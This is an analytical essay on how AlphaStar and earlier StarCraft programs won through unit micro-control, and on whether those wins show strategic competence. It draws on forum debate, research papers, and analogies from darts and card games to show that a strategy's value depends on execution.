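Suppose each shell would otherwise have killed five Zerglings. Twenty tanks could then kill all 100 in one salvo. If each shell kills only one, the tanks need five salvos, and the Zerglings are running towards them the whole time.

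Several readers thought this was a kind of cheating. One guessed that the bot was reading each tank's target from the game, and another doubted that a human could predict which Zergling a tank would hit. Gadd and Blid replied that the bot only predicted that the tank would fire at the closest one. For part of the demonstration, they had also changed the rule so that the tanks preferred Zerglings with many others around them, and the bot still worked. But they had written the new rule themselves, so the bot could account for it. A human player who aimed the tanks by hand would be harder to predict.

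The demonstration has other limits. Gadd and Blid gave no figure for the same charge without the bot, so we can't calculate how much the splitting added. They reported that they "failed horribly" when they controlled the Marines and Zerglings themselves, but they weren't professional players. One reader pointed out that the Marines had unlimited room to retreat, which they wouldn't have in a normal game. The Zergling charge also needed about 8,000 actions per minute, far more than AlphaStar was allowed. Still, the result shows that an army can win a battle that looks hopeless if its controller knows exactly how the enemy will choose its targets.

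A player can use the same knowledge to decide which unit takes the damage. If the enemy always attacks whatever is closest, the player can put a healthy unit in front and keep the wounded ones behind it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) includes two similar ready-made tactics, one that lures enemy units out of position and one that sacrifices a few units as bait.

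### How programs choose among these tactics

Automaton 2000 handled only two situations, but a program that plays whole games has to choose a tactic for each unit at each moment. Many of these programs start with scripts, which *Portfolio Search and Optimization for General Strategy Game-Playing* (2021) defines as functions that take the game state and one unit and return an action for that unit. Its examples include attacking the closest enemy, attacking the weakest, running away and running towards friends.

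Even the simplest scripts can be effective. TorchCraftAI describes attacking the closest enemy as a strong baseline that is hard but feasible to beat. A more flexible script scores every enemy and attacks the one with the highest score. In *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), a language model reviews a short scoring function of this kind for weaknesses after a battle.

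A program can also search by simulating different moves and comparing the results. UAlbertaBot's simulator used alpha-beta search, a method used in chess programs. The search treats the battle as if the two sides took turns, and assumes that the program will choose its best move and the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. After looking a few moves ahead, it quickly plays out the rest of the fight with both sides following the No-Overkill script, then scores the result.

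The difficulty is the number of combinations. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* estimates that a unit has about ten possible actions at any moment, so eight units would have 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, possible joint moves. The survey reports that a version of alpha-beta search could handle battles of up to eight units against eight. In Schneider and Buro's tests, with four units on each side, the search usually looked four moves ahead.

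Portfolio search reduces the problem by choosing among scripts instead of individual actions. If each of eight units follows either the No-Overkill script or a kiting script, there are only 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, combinations. UAlbertaBot's version starts with one assignment of scripts, tries each script once for each unit, and keeps the changes that improve the simulated result. One pass takes about 16 trials rather than 256.

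Schneider and Buro also tested which directions a unit should be able to move in. The existing simulator considered only north, south, east and west. They first replaced these with moves towards the two closest enemies and the two closest friends, which did worse. The units soon clumped together, so both friends lay in nearly the same direction, as did both enemies, and the program had few distinct moves to choose from. They then tried moves towards the closest enemy, directly away from it and to either side. This improved the win rate of both alpha-beta search and the No-Overkill script in all three line-ups: four Dragoons, four Zealots, and two of each.

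### The Stalkers that beat the Immortals

AlphaStar didn't follow scripts like these, but the same tactics decided its fourth game against Komincz. The agent built many Stalkers, and Komincz responded in the standard way, with Immortals, a heavier Protoss unit that normally beats them. Against a human opponent, this would probably have worked.

AlphaStar's Stalkers had Blink, an ability that instantly moves a unit a short distance. A Stalker could blink into range, fire, and blink away before it died, without having to walk back under fire. Irpan describes how AlphaStar split its Stalkers into three groups and made hit-and-run attacks on Komincz's army with all three at once. These attacks gradually killed all the Immortals, and AlphaStar won the game.

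According to The Verge's report, *DeepMind's AI agents conquer human pros at StarCraft II*, the commentators said that controlling units in three places at once would be impossible for a human. Komincz said human opponents are "not going to be microing their Stalkers this nicely". One forum user, an experienced player, guessed that AlphaStar's control was worth an extra 10 to 20 per cent of army size.

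The agent also made some bad mistakes in this game. Players commenting on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* noticed that it jumped forward and lost about seven Stalkers in exchange for a single Immortal. Komincz's Dark Templars, which are nearly invisible soldiers, destroyed the building that produces Observers, and AlphaStar never replaced it. It also attacked one of its own buildings. Few professionals could expect to win after these mistakes, which suggests that AlphaStar's advantage in combat was very large.

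In the live game a month later, Komincz again met an army made up mostly of Stalkers, and this time his Immortals won. He was playing against the less-trained camera agent, so the two games aren't a controlled comparison. But the result suggests that Immortals were a good answer to Stalkers, and that AlphaStar had needed exceptional control to beat the Immortals in December.

Better control also decided fights in which neither side had the stronger units. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) describes a game in which AlphaStar and Komincz had almost the same resources. Each side brought three Stalkers to a fight, and AlphaStar forced Komincz's to retreat. The commentator Artosis said that "whoever can control better is going to take that advantage". Whether it made sense to build so many Stalkers depends on how well a player can use them.

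### What these tactics require

All of these tactics rely on local information: where the nearby units are, how many hit points they have, how far they can shoot and when they can next fire. A program also has to calculate quickly and act at the right moment. It doesn't need to know why the opponent built those units, what the opponent is hiding elsewhere or what the opponent plans to do in five minutes.

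Ontañón and colleagues similarly divide play into strategy, tactics and reactive control (roughly, the control of individual units in battle). A change of strategy takes about three minutes to play out, a change of tactics about 30 seconds, and a change in reactive control about one second. Uncertainty about the opponent's intentions matters most for strategy and least for reactive control, where a program can act on what it observes directly.

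Reactive control involves some planning ahead, although the survey describes it as involving none. Alpha-beta search looks several moves ahead, and kiting only works if a unit leaves before the pursuer arrives. But this planning covers only the fight in progress and needs only a modest prediction about the opponent, such as which Zergling a tank will shoot next.

A program may not need an accurate estimate of its opponent's skill, and may even gain from a wrong one. One Team Liquid user argued that AlphaStar, having practised against itself, entered battles as if both sides would control their units almost perfectly. Komincz couldn't do that, so fights that AlphaStar rated as even were in its favour. Nobody tested this explanation.

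Deciding whether to fight is harder, because the rest of the enemy's army may be just out of sight. Deciding what to build beforehand is also harder. When Ontañón and colleagues wrote their survey, more than a decade ago, programs could already control every unit separately, yet the best ranked between D and D+ on a popular online ladder for the original StarCraft, while average amateurs ranked between C+ and B. Combat also wasn't always what separated the best programs from the rest. UAlbertaBot won a major competition for StarCraft programs in 2013, though Schneider and Buro considered its control of units in battle one of its weaker parts.

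## Strategic competence and whether winning shows it

Older StarCraft programs had good unit control but still weren't strong, so AlphaStar must have made better decisions about what to do, though its wins don't show how much better. An expert can follow a mediocre plan and still easily beat a beginner, and a program with superhuman control might be able to beat a professional the same way.

### Five parts of strategic competence

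Skill at choosing what to do is too broad to check as a whole against a recording of a game, but an observer can more easily check five separate parts of it.

| Part | What an observer can look for | How a player can win without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plan | An opening that suits the map, the races and the opponent | By using one strong plan in every game |
| Gathering information | Scouts that look for particular buildings or units at useful times | By guessing correctly, or by attacking before it matters |
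| Revising the plan | A change of army or timing after seeing something new | By meeting opponents who can't punish the original plan |
| Valuing a position | Taking fights that favour the player and avoiding the rest | By controlling units so well that bad fights turn out well |
| Preparing for later stages | Early spending on bases, technology and upgrades that pay off later | By ending the game early |

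Tactics are the separate skill of fighting a particular battle, such as choosing which side to attack from and which units to send first. Strategy determines whether to fight that battle and with what army. Deciding whether to attack or retreat requires both skills, because the choice depends on the wider state of the game and on how well the player expects to fight.

Strategic competence also differs from the ability to explain a plan. Human players usually have both. A former semi-professional, replying to Korzekwa on the forum LessWrong, says that players can mostly tell you why they made a manoeuvre, even if they had never put the reason into words before. AlphaStar produces only game commands, so it cannot explain its choices. But a player can correctly sense that a fight is lost without being able to say why, and a commentator who explains an excellent plan may still choose badly when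 playing. AlphaStar's choices are therefore better evidence of its strategic competence than its inability to explain them.

The same former player objects to separating thought from mechanics. Professionals can tap keys far faster than they act in battle, so this player thinks they are limited by how quickly they can work out the next action, not by their hands, and that AlphaStar's "inhuman" moves come from working it out faster. The objection is partly right, since good unit control involves many correct decisions. But battle orders need careful aim and tapping doesn't, so tapping speed doesn't show how fast a person could give them. And even if unit control is a kind of fast thinking, it is thinking about the fight in progress, and a player who is very good at it can still choose the wrong army.

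### Choosing a plan

On the European ladder, AlphaStar picked its own strategy in each game. DeepMind had trained one neural network for each race, and each network could play many strategies.

Diego Schwimer, a professional who plays as Kelazhur, told DeepMind that AlphaStar had "strategies and a style that are entirely its own", and wondered how much of the game professionals had explored. Komincz also thought it had developed its own strategies, though he could still spot some of its weaknesses. These are informed opinions, but DeepMind selected and published them, and it thanks both players for their advice.

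An unusual strategy can also win because the opponent hasn't seen it before. After the January 2019 broadcast, Wünsch defended Komincz in a post that Fortune (2019) reproduced, saying it is hard to face an opponent that plays completely differently from a human when you have no experience of it. The AI researcher Vanessa Volz made the same point in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*. AlphaStar built far more Stalkers and workers than the professionals were used to, and Volz said it was unclear whether this was "out-thinking or rather out-surprising the human player". The ten games couldn't settle this, because each was against a different agent and neither professional could get used to any one of them.

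Some of the variety in those games also came from the researchers. According to Korzekwa, training encouraged each agent in the early league to use its own set of units. Vinyals gave the example of an agent that "liked" Disruptors, Protoss units whose explosions also hurt their own side. Such an agent might get a reward of 1 for winning, but 2 for winning after building at least one Disruptor. The match report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* lists the very large number of Disruptors among AlphaStar's questionable decisions, along with the damage they did to its own army. The researchers therefore chose part of that strategy, and the agent learned to win with it.

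The ladder version used a narrower range of strategies than the praise suggests. In the LessWrong post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), orthonormal, who used to watch a lot of professional StarCraft II, wrote that it had a few solid openings for each race and carried them out at Grandmaster level. The Zerg agent predictably attacked early, and an opponent who expected the attack could easily stop it.

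The final ladder version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. The Zerg result fits orthonormal's view that Zerg, which depends most on reacting to the opponent, was a weak point. But the Terran result was the same, and 30 games per race are too few to conclude much from the difference.

### The surplus of workers

The best-known strategy that AlphaStar may have discovered was routinely building more workers than it seemed to need. A base has a limited number of mineral patches, so once enough workers are mining them, additional workers bring in little. Human players learn early to stop building workers at about that point, but AlphaStar continued.

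Building more workers than a base can use can make sense. Suppose a base can keep 16 workers fully busy, and the opponent raids it and kills four. A player who started with 16 loses a quarter of the base's income until replacements arrive, while one who started with 20 loses almost none. But the extra workers cost money that could have gone into soldiers, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how often raids succeed.

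This makes the surplus a useful test of whether AlphaStar had found something humans had missed. Professionals play for prize money and study each other's games closely, so they have good reason to copy an opening that works. They also knew about the idea, because StarCraft players discussed it at length in early 2019.

Professionals don't seem to have adopted AlphaStar's practice of building surplus workers as protection against raids. At the end of 2020, one follower of the Global StarCraft II League, the leading Korean tournament, counted 1,003 league games since AlphaStar's demonstration and knew of none in which a professional had done this. Some players had built extra workers for other reasons, such as being trapped in their base by the opponent, being about to move workers to a new base, or preparing a timed attack. The follower concluded that professionals thought AlphaStar was wrong.

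That is one person's count, and professionals can be slow to change their habits. But players of this game adopt new openings quickly and had two years to do so, so the result counts against the idea that AlphaStar taught humans something about managing an economy. It doesn't prove that the extra workers were a mistake for AlphaStar, which faced different opponents in training and controlled its units differently. On the day of the broadcast, one forum user proposed a direct test: train agents under several different speed limits and see whether they all build extra workers. If they did, the habit would probably be good in general and not just suited to one very fast player.

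### Scouting and changing course

Players use "scouting" mainly to mean looking at the opponent's buildings, because these reveal which units will appear later. Seeing an army on its way also helps, but it leaves much less time to respond.

AlphaStar was reasonably good at spotting an approaching army. It moved its units into position and sent suitable ones to defend. It was worse at scouting buildings, though players disagreed about how much worse. One viewer concluded from the replays that AlphaStar didn't scout buildings at all, then retracted this after watching Vinyals and Wünsch on a StarCraft talk show. They showed AlphaStar checking specifically for a Lair, the building that gives a Zerg player access to stronger units, and trying unsuccessfully to hide a building of its own. But by the viewer's account, they agreed that AlphaStar scouted less well than it did other things, and that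 this limited some of its strategies.

AlphaStar did poorly at acting on information. Korzekwa notes that the suspected AlphaStar accounts on the ladder failed to change tactics when their strategy wasn't working. Another commenter, replying to Korzekwa, says that they didn't switch to a different kind of army mid-game. A strong human who sees the opponent building units that counter ground troops might keep attacking as a distraction while preparing aircraft. Players who studied AlphaStar's replays didn't find it doing anything like this.

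On the ladder, one AlphaStar network played every game for a given race, and Vinyals and colleagues gave it a memory of what it had observed and done since the start of the game. It was therefore equipped to change strategy during a game, but it hadn't learned to do so well. An explanation that circulated at the time, suggested by a commenter, was that AlphaStar couldn't change strategy because it was a collection of specialised agents with no way of handing control from one to another. That was a fair guess about the agents in the January matches, but it is wrong for the ladder version.

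### Judging when to fight

The strongest evidence for AlphaStar's strategic competence comes from its decisions about when to fight. Wünsch told DeepMind that it was "very skilled at assessing its strategic position" and knew exactly when to engage and when to back off. He was working with the team by then, but spectators unconnected to DeepMind said much the same. One thought its most underrated strength was judging whether its army could beat the one it faced.

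AlphaStar chose its actions during a match without calculating a score for the position. In training it had a value function, which estimated from the current situation who was likely to win. Vinyals and colleagues used these estimates to improve the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, and then dropped them because the finished agent didn't need them. Any judgement of the position during a match therefore had to be built into the policy.

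Their tests also show how hard it is to value a position using only one side's view. During training, the value function used both players' views, although the finished agent played with only its own. In a simplified experiment against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained this way won 82 per cent of their games on average. Agents trained with a value function that used only their own view won 22 per cent.

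AlphaStar's judgement still failed in some situations. One player reviewed the longest of its games as Terran against Zerg and thought its control was excellent and its economy well run, but its anticipation very poor. The opponent repeatedly lured its army away with small groups of Zerglings, and AlphaStar also left a base undefended. A human would probably have become suspicious after the first time. AlphaStar seems to have been good at comparing two armies it could see but bad at inferring why an opponent would offer it an easy target.

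### Buildings and the later game

AlphaStar was bad at positioning buildings. Positioning is a good test of preparation because the whole arrangement can decide whether a base survives an attack, even though a single building rarely matters much.

Terran players often protect a base by closing its entrance with supply depots, which they can lower into the ground to let their own units through and raise to keep enemies out. AlphaStar built depots near the entrance and raised them when an attack came. But in one game it left gaps in the wall, so the enemy units ran straight in, and AlphaStar raised the depots behind them.

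Orthonormal describes a worse mistake. AlphaStar trapped its newly built units between its own factories. Terran factories can lift off the ground, so AlphaStar could have lifted one to let the units out. Instead, it destroyed one and began rebuilding it in the same place before the units could leave.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suspected that this game came from the weakest version of AlphaStar, which was trained only to imitate humans and might never have learned to recover from such a mess. Another reader compared the video with DeepMind's published replays and found that it came from the middle version, after 27 days in the league, when AlphaStar already ranked in the top 0.5 per cent. Christiano accepted the example and expected the final version to make the same kind of mistake.

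Korzekwa reports that players kept sharing games in which the suspected accounts blocked themselves into their own bases or crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy.

### The match against Serral

AlphaStar's best result came in the same week as the *Nature* paper, when it beat Serral, a Zerg player and the 2018 world champion, four games to one. They played at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in Anaheim, where the company had set up computers on 1 and 2 November 2019 so that visitors could play against AlphaStar. Digital Trends' *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (2019) described the program as nearly impossible to beat.

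Days earlier, Dave Churchill had said that AlphaStar was nowhere near world champion level. The result against Serral makes that claim hard to defend without qualification. The result is also much better evidence than the win over Wünsch, because Serral was playing his own race.

The games look less one-sided than the score. According to orthonormal, who reviewed them, AlphaStar played three as Protoss, its strongest race, and won all three with superb economic management and unit control. It attacked with several Disruptors at once, which humans find extremely difficult in the middle of a battle. But it also left holes between its buildings, and Zerg units came through and killed its workers. In one game it built the wrong units to fight Serral's army, lost its entire force, and only just won with a final attack.

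In its one game as Zerg, it again attacked early. The attack was very polished and narrowly succeeded, though orthonormal thought Serral saw it coming and could have stopped it by playing more safely.

AlphaStar lost the game it played as Terran against Serral. It failed to wall off its bases, and it built only units that are good at stopping an early Zerg attack. Serral later produced stronger units and began destroying AlphaStar's armies. AlphaStar kept replacing them with the same units until it lost. Orthonormal suspected that the Zerg agents in the league had never learned to play a long game, so the Terran agent had never needed to learn how to beat one.

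The 4–1 score warrants caution because five games is a small sample and Serral played without a warm-up or his own equipment. A streamer playing under the same conditions at the same event beat AlphaStar seven games to three, and one person who watched thought the streamer had largely figured the program out by the end. The best player in the world against humans may not be the best against a program with very different strengths and weaknesses.

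The result is still significant because AlphaStar beat a world champion four times under much tighter limits than it had in January. Its choices were at least good enough for its economy and control to win the games, which no earlier StarCraft program had managed.

### Orthonormal's argument about causal reasoning

Orthonormal thinks that AlphaStar's mistakes have a common cause, namely that it lacks causal reasoning. In this context, causal reasoning means working out what a move would lead to, including how the opponent could answer it, before making it. The argument in orthonormal's post runs roughly as follows:

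1. AlphaStar has no representation of move and countermove. A human can think, "If I do this, they could do that, so I had better do something else." AlphaStar can't.
2. Training only removes habits that lose. If some agents in the league learn a plan that beats a certain habit, agents without that habit replace the ones that have it.
3. This process covers only plans that some agent has actually tried. Covering as many as humans do would have taken more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.
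4. AlphaStar therefore has no decent response to plans that it never met in training, and is bad at adjusting its own plan to what it scouts.

Orthonormal doubts that any known form of reinforcement learning could fix this. At best, it would slowly produce a policy that makes the same moves a reasoning agent would.

Much of AlphaStar's record fits this argument. It raised its depots at the right moment but didn't make sure they formed a wall, as if it had learned what players do but not what the wall was for. Another player noticed that AlphaStar tended to destroy a small obstacle outside its base. Humans do this to avoid clicking on the obstacle by accident during a battle. AlphaStar can't misclick, so it gained nothing by doing this. It had probably copied the habit from human replays and never lost a game because of it.

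The first premise is harder to establish than it looks. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar as "model free", meaning that it has no component for predicting what will happen next and doesn't search through possible futures before it acts. But that doesn't rule out something inside its network doing a similar job. Christiano replied that causal reasoning is just another type of computation and that training could eventually produce it, though perhaps only in a much larger network and at great expense. AlphaStar's network was small by later standards, with 55 million weights in use during play.

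Christiano's example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. With the search switched off, the network picks a move directly from the current position, yet by Christiano's account it still plays about as well as the professional Fan Hui. It also plays well in positions that never came up in training. Christiano asked what would count as reasoning if this is only a matter of "if I see X, I do Y".

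Another commenter pointed out that AlphaGo Zero used search during training, so it could learn from many lines of play it had simulated but never played, including bad ones that never appear in serious games because everyone knows how to punish them. AlphaStar could learn only from games it had played or copied, because that kind of search doesn't work in StarCraft, which has too many possible actions, runs too long and hides too much from the players.

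Christiano thought this was a difference of degree, with search perhaps speeding up learning tenfold, and saw no difference in principle between strategy in Go and strategy in StarCraft. On the general question, Christiano has the stronger argument. The Go network shows that a program can handle new positions well without searching during play, so the absence of search can't prove the absence of reasoning. But it doesn't show that AlphaStar had learned to do the same, and the evidence for that has to come from AlphaStar's own games.

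On those games, orthonormal's conclusion is too strong as stated. Vinyals and colleagues trained a set of agents to follow particular human strategies and tested AlphaStar against them at different points in its training. AlphaStar never practised against these agents, but its results against them improved as training went on. It also won most of its ladder games against high-ranking people, who were not part of its training league.

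These tests are fairly easy, though. AlphaStar had learned from human games, so the held-back agents' strategies can't have been very unfamiliar to it. In a *Nature* news report reprinted by Scientific American, Churchill still listed unfamiliar strategies among AlphaStar's weaknesses. A weaker version of orthonormal's claim holds up. AlphaStar responded worse the further a game moved from what its training had covered, and long games against strong Zerg players went far beyond that training. That is a serious strategic weakness whether or not the network contains anything that counts as causal reasoning.

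After the Serral match, orthonormal withdrew a different claim, that DeepMind had given up on beating the best players while presenting its result as a victory. But orthonormal thought the rest of the analysis still applied.

### Whether humans do what AlphaStar failed to do

People in this debate can easily overestimate human players. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging a nonhuman's performance against an inflated picture of what humans can do. If AlphaStar fails to invent brilliant new strategies mid-game, one should ask how often professionals invent them.

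According to a former semi-professional who replied to Korzekwa, players usually think up new strategies between games and refine them over dozens of practice games. By the time of a tournament, they have a mental decision tree with a prepared response to most things that could happen. They can even hold a conversation while they play, except at the most demanding moments.

If this is right, a professional in a match is also mostly carrying out plans made earlier. But AlphaStar's decision tree seems to have had fewer branches, especially for the late game. A professional who loses to something new can also work out an answer afterward, while AlphaStar didn't learn from its ladder games.

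### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Competence in this sense is knowledge inside the system, whereas strategic competence in StarCraft is a skill that shows in a player's choices. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction to machines and argues that a system can know more than its behaviour shows, because something unrelated to that knowledge interferes with its performance.

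Babies seem to know that things fall. When researchers show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. They still drop their favourite toys, but this seems to be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

Sometimes a difference in performance does reflect a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it is much more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability.

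AlphaStar's failure to free its trapped units looks more like a gap in strategic competence than a limit on execution. Lifting a building would have freed them, but AlphaStar didn't do it. DeepMind limited the ladder version to 22 actions in any five seconds, but lifting a building takes only one or two, while destroying and rebuilding it takes longer and uses more resources. AlphaStar also had the command available. Korzekwa describes a game in which the Dutch streamer Lowko watched an opponent, later identified as a likely AlphaStar account, lift its buildings off the ground after it had clearly lost.

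Weak scouting is less clear evidence of poor strategy. DeepMind counted every camera movement as one of the 22 actions, so looking around left AlphaStar fewer for fighting or building. An agent under that limit might scout too little even if it knew how to use the information. DeepMind could have stopped counting camera movements toward the limit and checked whether AlphaStar scouted more and changed its plans accordingly. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a similar finding that extra demands in a test can hide the abilities of newer AI models.

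Firestone also discusses game-playing programs, whose strategies can look almost nonsensical to human experts. Firestone suggests that some of the strangeness might come from advantages such as a view of the whole map or superhuman reactions, and that without them the programs might play more like people. AlphaStar's ladder version provides a rough test. It had to use a camera and act more slowly, but Schwimer still found its play unimaginably unusual. The advantages it lost can't have been the only reason it played so strangely, though it kept others, such as never pressing the wrong key.

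Firestone is mainly concerned with failures that make a machine look less capable than it is. AlphaStar raises the opposite problem, because a win can make a player look more capable than it is. Firestone acknowledges this problem too, as the familiar case where a human and a machine do equally well for different reasons. When one professional beats another, we can usually assume that the winner scouts, adapts and prepares for the late game, because humans rarely reach professional level without these skills, but AlphaStar reached it with a different mix of skills.

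### Korzekwa's two possibilities

Korzekwa concluded in a 2019 analysis that either AI can plan for the long term, solve basic problems of game theory, balance competing priorities and develop tactics that work, or some tasks that seem to require all of this actually require little of it.

Some readers argued that StarCraft must not require planning, because AlphaStar had reached a very high level with a network that does no explicit planning. That conclusion is premature because it assumes that a network without a search component can't be planning, which Christiano disputed.

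A better answer is that each of Korzekwa's possibilities is true of different parts of the game. AlphaStar had learned to turn a good opening into a strong economy and a well-timed attack, and usually to choose the right fights. It was much worse at scouting buildings, changing its army and preparing for a long game, yet it still finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. Reaching that level must therefore require less of those three skills than most people had thought, at least for a player with AlphaStar's control and its ability to keep every building producing. A person without those advantages might still need all three skills, as AlphaStar's Terran agent did once its game against Serral had gone on long enough.

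## Why the best strategy depends on execution

A good strategist picks an army that suits the player's abilities, and AlphaStar's abilities included superhuman control. A human who kept building Stalkers against Immortals would be making a mistake, but AlphaStar won with them against Komincz. Building them was therefore arguably the right decision, and critics were wrong to treat AlphaStar's control as a substitute for good strategy. The game is a problem for judging AlphaStar's plans separately from its control, because doing so assumes that a plan is good or bad no matter who carries it out.

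The most serious objection to separating strategic competence from mechanical precision is that nobody can judge a plan without knowing how well the player can carry it out. Someone who raises this objection can still accept that both abilities exist.

### Where to aim a dart

Darts is a simpler game with the same problem. A player chooses where to aim (strategy) and then throws (execution). The highest-scoring target is the treble 20, a thin strip worth 60 points, but the sectors on either side are worth only 1 and 5. In *A Statistician Plays Darts*, Tibshirani, Price and Taylor point out that most players aim at the treble 20 whatever their ability, and that this isn't always the best choice.

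The Conversation summarises Tibshirani's advice that darts players accurate to within 5 millimetres should aim at the treble 20, and those accurate to within 25 millimetres at the treble 19. Those accurate only to 60 millimetres should aim a little below and to the left of the centre. A poor player who copies the champions and aims at the treble 20 averages 10.2 points a throw, compared with 12.8 for throwing at random.

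The best target can also change abruptly when a player's aim gets slightly worse. *Where to stand when playing darts?* (2020) assumes that a dart is equally likely to land anywhere in a circle around the point of aim. The best place to aim is the treble 20 until the circle's radius reaches 39 millimetres, when it jumps to the 19 sector, near the bottom of the board. At 43 millimetres it jumps again, to a spot near the treble 7, where a miss has a fair chance of scoring 16 or 19.

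### Two strategies and two levels of execution

To make the objection exact, let W(s, e) be the chance of winning with strategy s and execution e. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Strategy | Human execution | Machine execution |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced army | 50% | 60% |
| Stalker army | 35% | 80% |

The balanced army is better by 15 percentage points with human execution, while the Stalker army is better by 20 points with machine execution. Machine execution helps both armies, but it helps Stalkers far more because a player who acts fast enough can blink every wounded Stalker to safety and use it again. The better army therefore depends on how well the player can execute, and a human who copied the machine's choice would lose more often.

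*Egyptian Ratscrew* (Diamond and Garcia, 2022) gives a real table of this kind for a card game. Players take turns adding cards to a pile. When certain combinations appear, such as two cards of the same rank, the first player to slap the pile wins it. A player who slaps at the wrong time loses one card. The usual strategy is to wait for a combination and slap quickly. Diamond and Garcia tested a gambler's strategy, slapping before seeing the new card whenever the pile already contains a face card or an ace. They simulated 100,000 games at each of several levels of execution, meaning how often players succeed when using their own method.

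| Success rate in execution | Games the gambler won against a player relying on reflexes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 91% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 75% | 49% |
| 70% | 37% |
| 50% | 6% |

Two players who both relied on reflexes would each win half their games, so gambling is the better choice at 80 per cent and very slightly worse at 75. The gambler's losses grow quickly because the gambler keeps forfeiting cards on failed slaps. The setting also changes how often the opponent's quick slaps succeed, so the simulation doesn't isolate one player's execution.

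### Dividing up the gain

In the invented StarCraft table, a human with the balanced army wins 50 per cent of games and a machine with Stalkers wins 80 per cent. An evaluator could estimate how much of the 30-point gain comes from strategy by changing strategy and execution one at a time, but the answer depends on which changes first.

| Order of changes | Win rate | Credit to strategy | Credit to execution |
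|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, then execution | 50% → 35% → 80% | −15 | +45 |
| Execution, then strategy | 50% → 60% → 80% | +20 | +10 |

In the first calculation, the machine won despite its strategy. In the second, strategy produced two-thirds of the gain. Both calculations are correct. They differ because machine execution adds 45 points to the Stalker army and only 10 to the balanced army. The difference between those two effects, 35 points, is called the interaction:

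[W(Stalkers, machine) − W(Stalkers, human)] − [W(balanced, machine) − W(balanced, human)] = 45 − 10 = 35

Without an interaction, the order wouldn't matter. Stalkers with machine execution would win only 45 per cent of the time, and either calculation would give −15 points to strategy and +10 to execution. With the interaction, 35 points come from combining Stalkers with machine execution, and there is no fact about how much of that belongs to each. Averaging the two orders gives 2.5 points to strategy and 27.5 to execution, but this is only a convention, since no change of army in the table raises the win rate by 2.5 points.

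How much strategy contributed therefore depends on the baseline. Different baselines can explain some of the disagreement about AlphaStar. A critic who imagines a human playing AlphaStar's strategy has the 35 per cent figure in mind. A defender who starts from the 60 per cent for AlphaStar's control with an ordinary plan can fairly reply that the choice of army added 20 points. Slowing AlphaStar down lowers its result from 80 per cent to 35 if it has to keep building Stalkers, but only to 50 if it can choose again.

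A player's strategy is also different from the player's skill at choosing one. In the table, the human and the machine use different strategies, but each makes the best choice for its own execution, so neither is the better strategist. If the human gained the machine's control and knew it, the human would build Stalkers too and win 80 per cent of the time. If strategic competence means skill at choosing, execution accounts for the whole 30-point gap. This answer also depends on a baseline, the best strategy at each level of execution, which nobody knows for real StarCraft.

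### Games balanced for human hands

Designers adjust games around human play, and human players learn which strategies are good from the adjusted game. *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods* (Jaffe, 2013) defines balancing as the phase in which designers fine-tune a working game to make it "deep, fair, and interesting". In StarCraft II, the goal is for each race to beat every other about half the time, all else being equal (PCGamesN, *David Kim and the impossible balancing act of StarCraft 2*). Designers check this using games played by people, so the win rates already reflect human limits.

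Some of those limits are deliberate. In *Q & A With David Kim*, David Kim, who worked on the game's balance at Blizzard, responded to complaints that even professionals couldn't keep up with Spawn Larvae, an ability that Zerg players use to produce more units. He explained that Blizzard intentionally makes different things difficult for different races. Spawn Larvae is harder to manage than the other races' corresponding abilities, but Zerg players find it easier to produce units in other ways. Kim didn't mind that nobody had mastered Spawn Larvae perfectly. A program that never forgets to use the ability would get the advantages of playing Zerg without the difficulty that Blizzard intended to offset them.

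Designers also change the rules when a good counter to a unit exists but most people can't carry it out. Carriers are large Protoss ships that send out swarms of small Interceptors. Other races have units meant to destroy Carriers, but most players found it too difficult to attack the Carriers themselves, according to developer comments in GINX TV's *New Starcraft 2 Balance Changes, Bug Fixes, Map Pool Changes*. The developers made attacking units prefer other targets over Interceptors, partly to "even the micro requirement" between the two sides. The original rules would have been much less of a problem for a program that could pick out the Carriers.

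Riot Games' *Balance Framework Update*, written for a mobile version of League of Legends, gives the example of a character who wins 56 per cent of games among average players but less than half among skilled ones. Riot would probably weaken that character. If a character who is very hard to play well wins 47 per cent of games at every skill level, Riot would probably leave it alone, because such characters can be punishing when they are strong. Riot's skill groups reflect both judgement and control, so these examples don't isolate execution, but they show that designers expect a character's strength to depend on who is playing.

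Game designers can correct an imbalance with small changes. Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.14 Patch Notes*, released years after the AlphaStar matches, list a cut in the Immortal's mineral cost from 275 to 250 and a rise in the time between its shots from 1.04 to 1.14 seconds, both under 10 per cent. If AlphaStar's control was worth an extra 10 to 20 per cent of army size, as one forum user guessed, it mattered more than changes of this kind.

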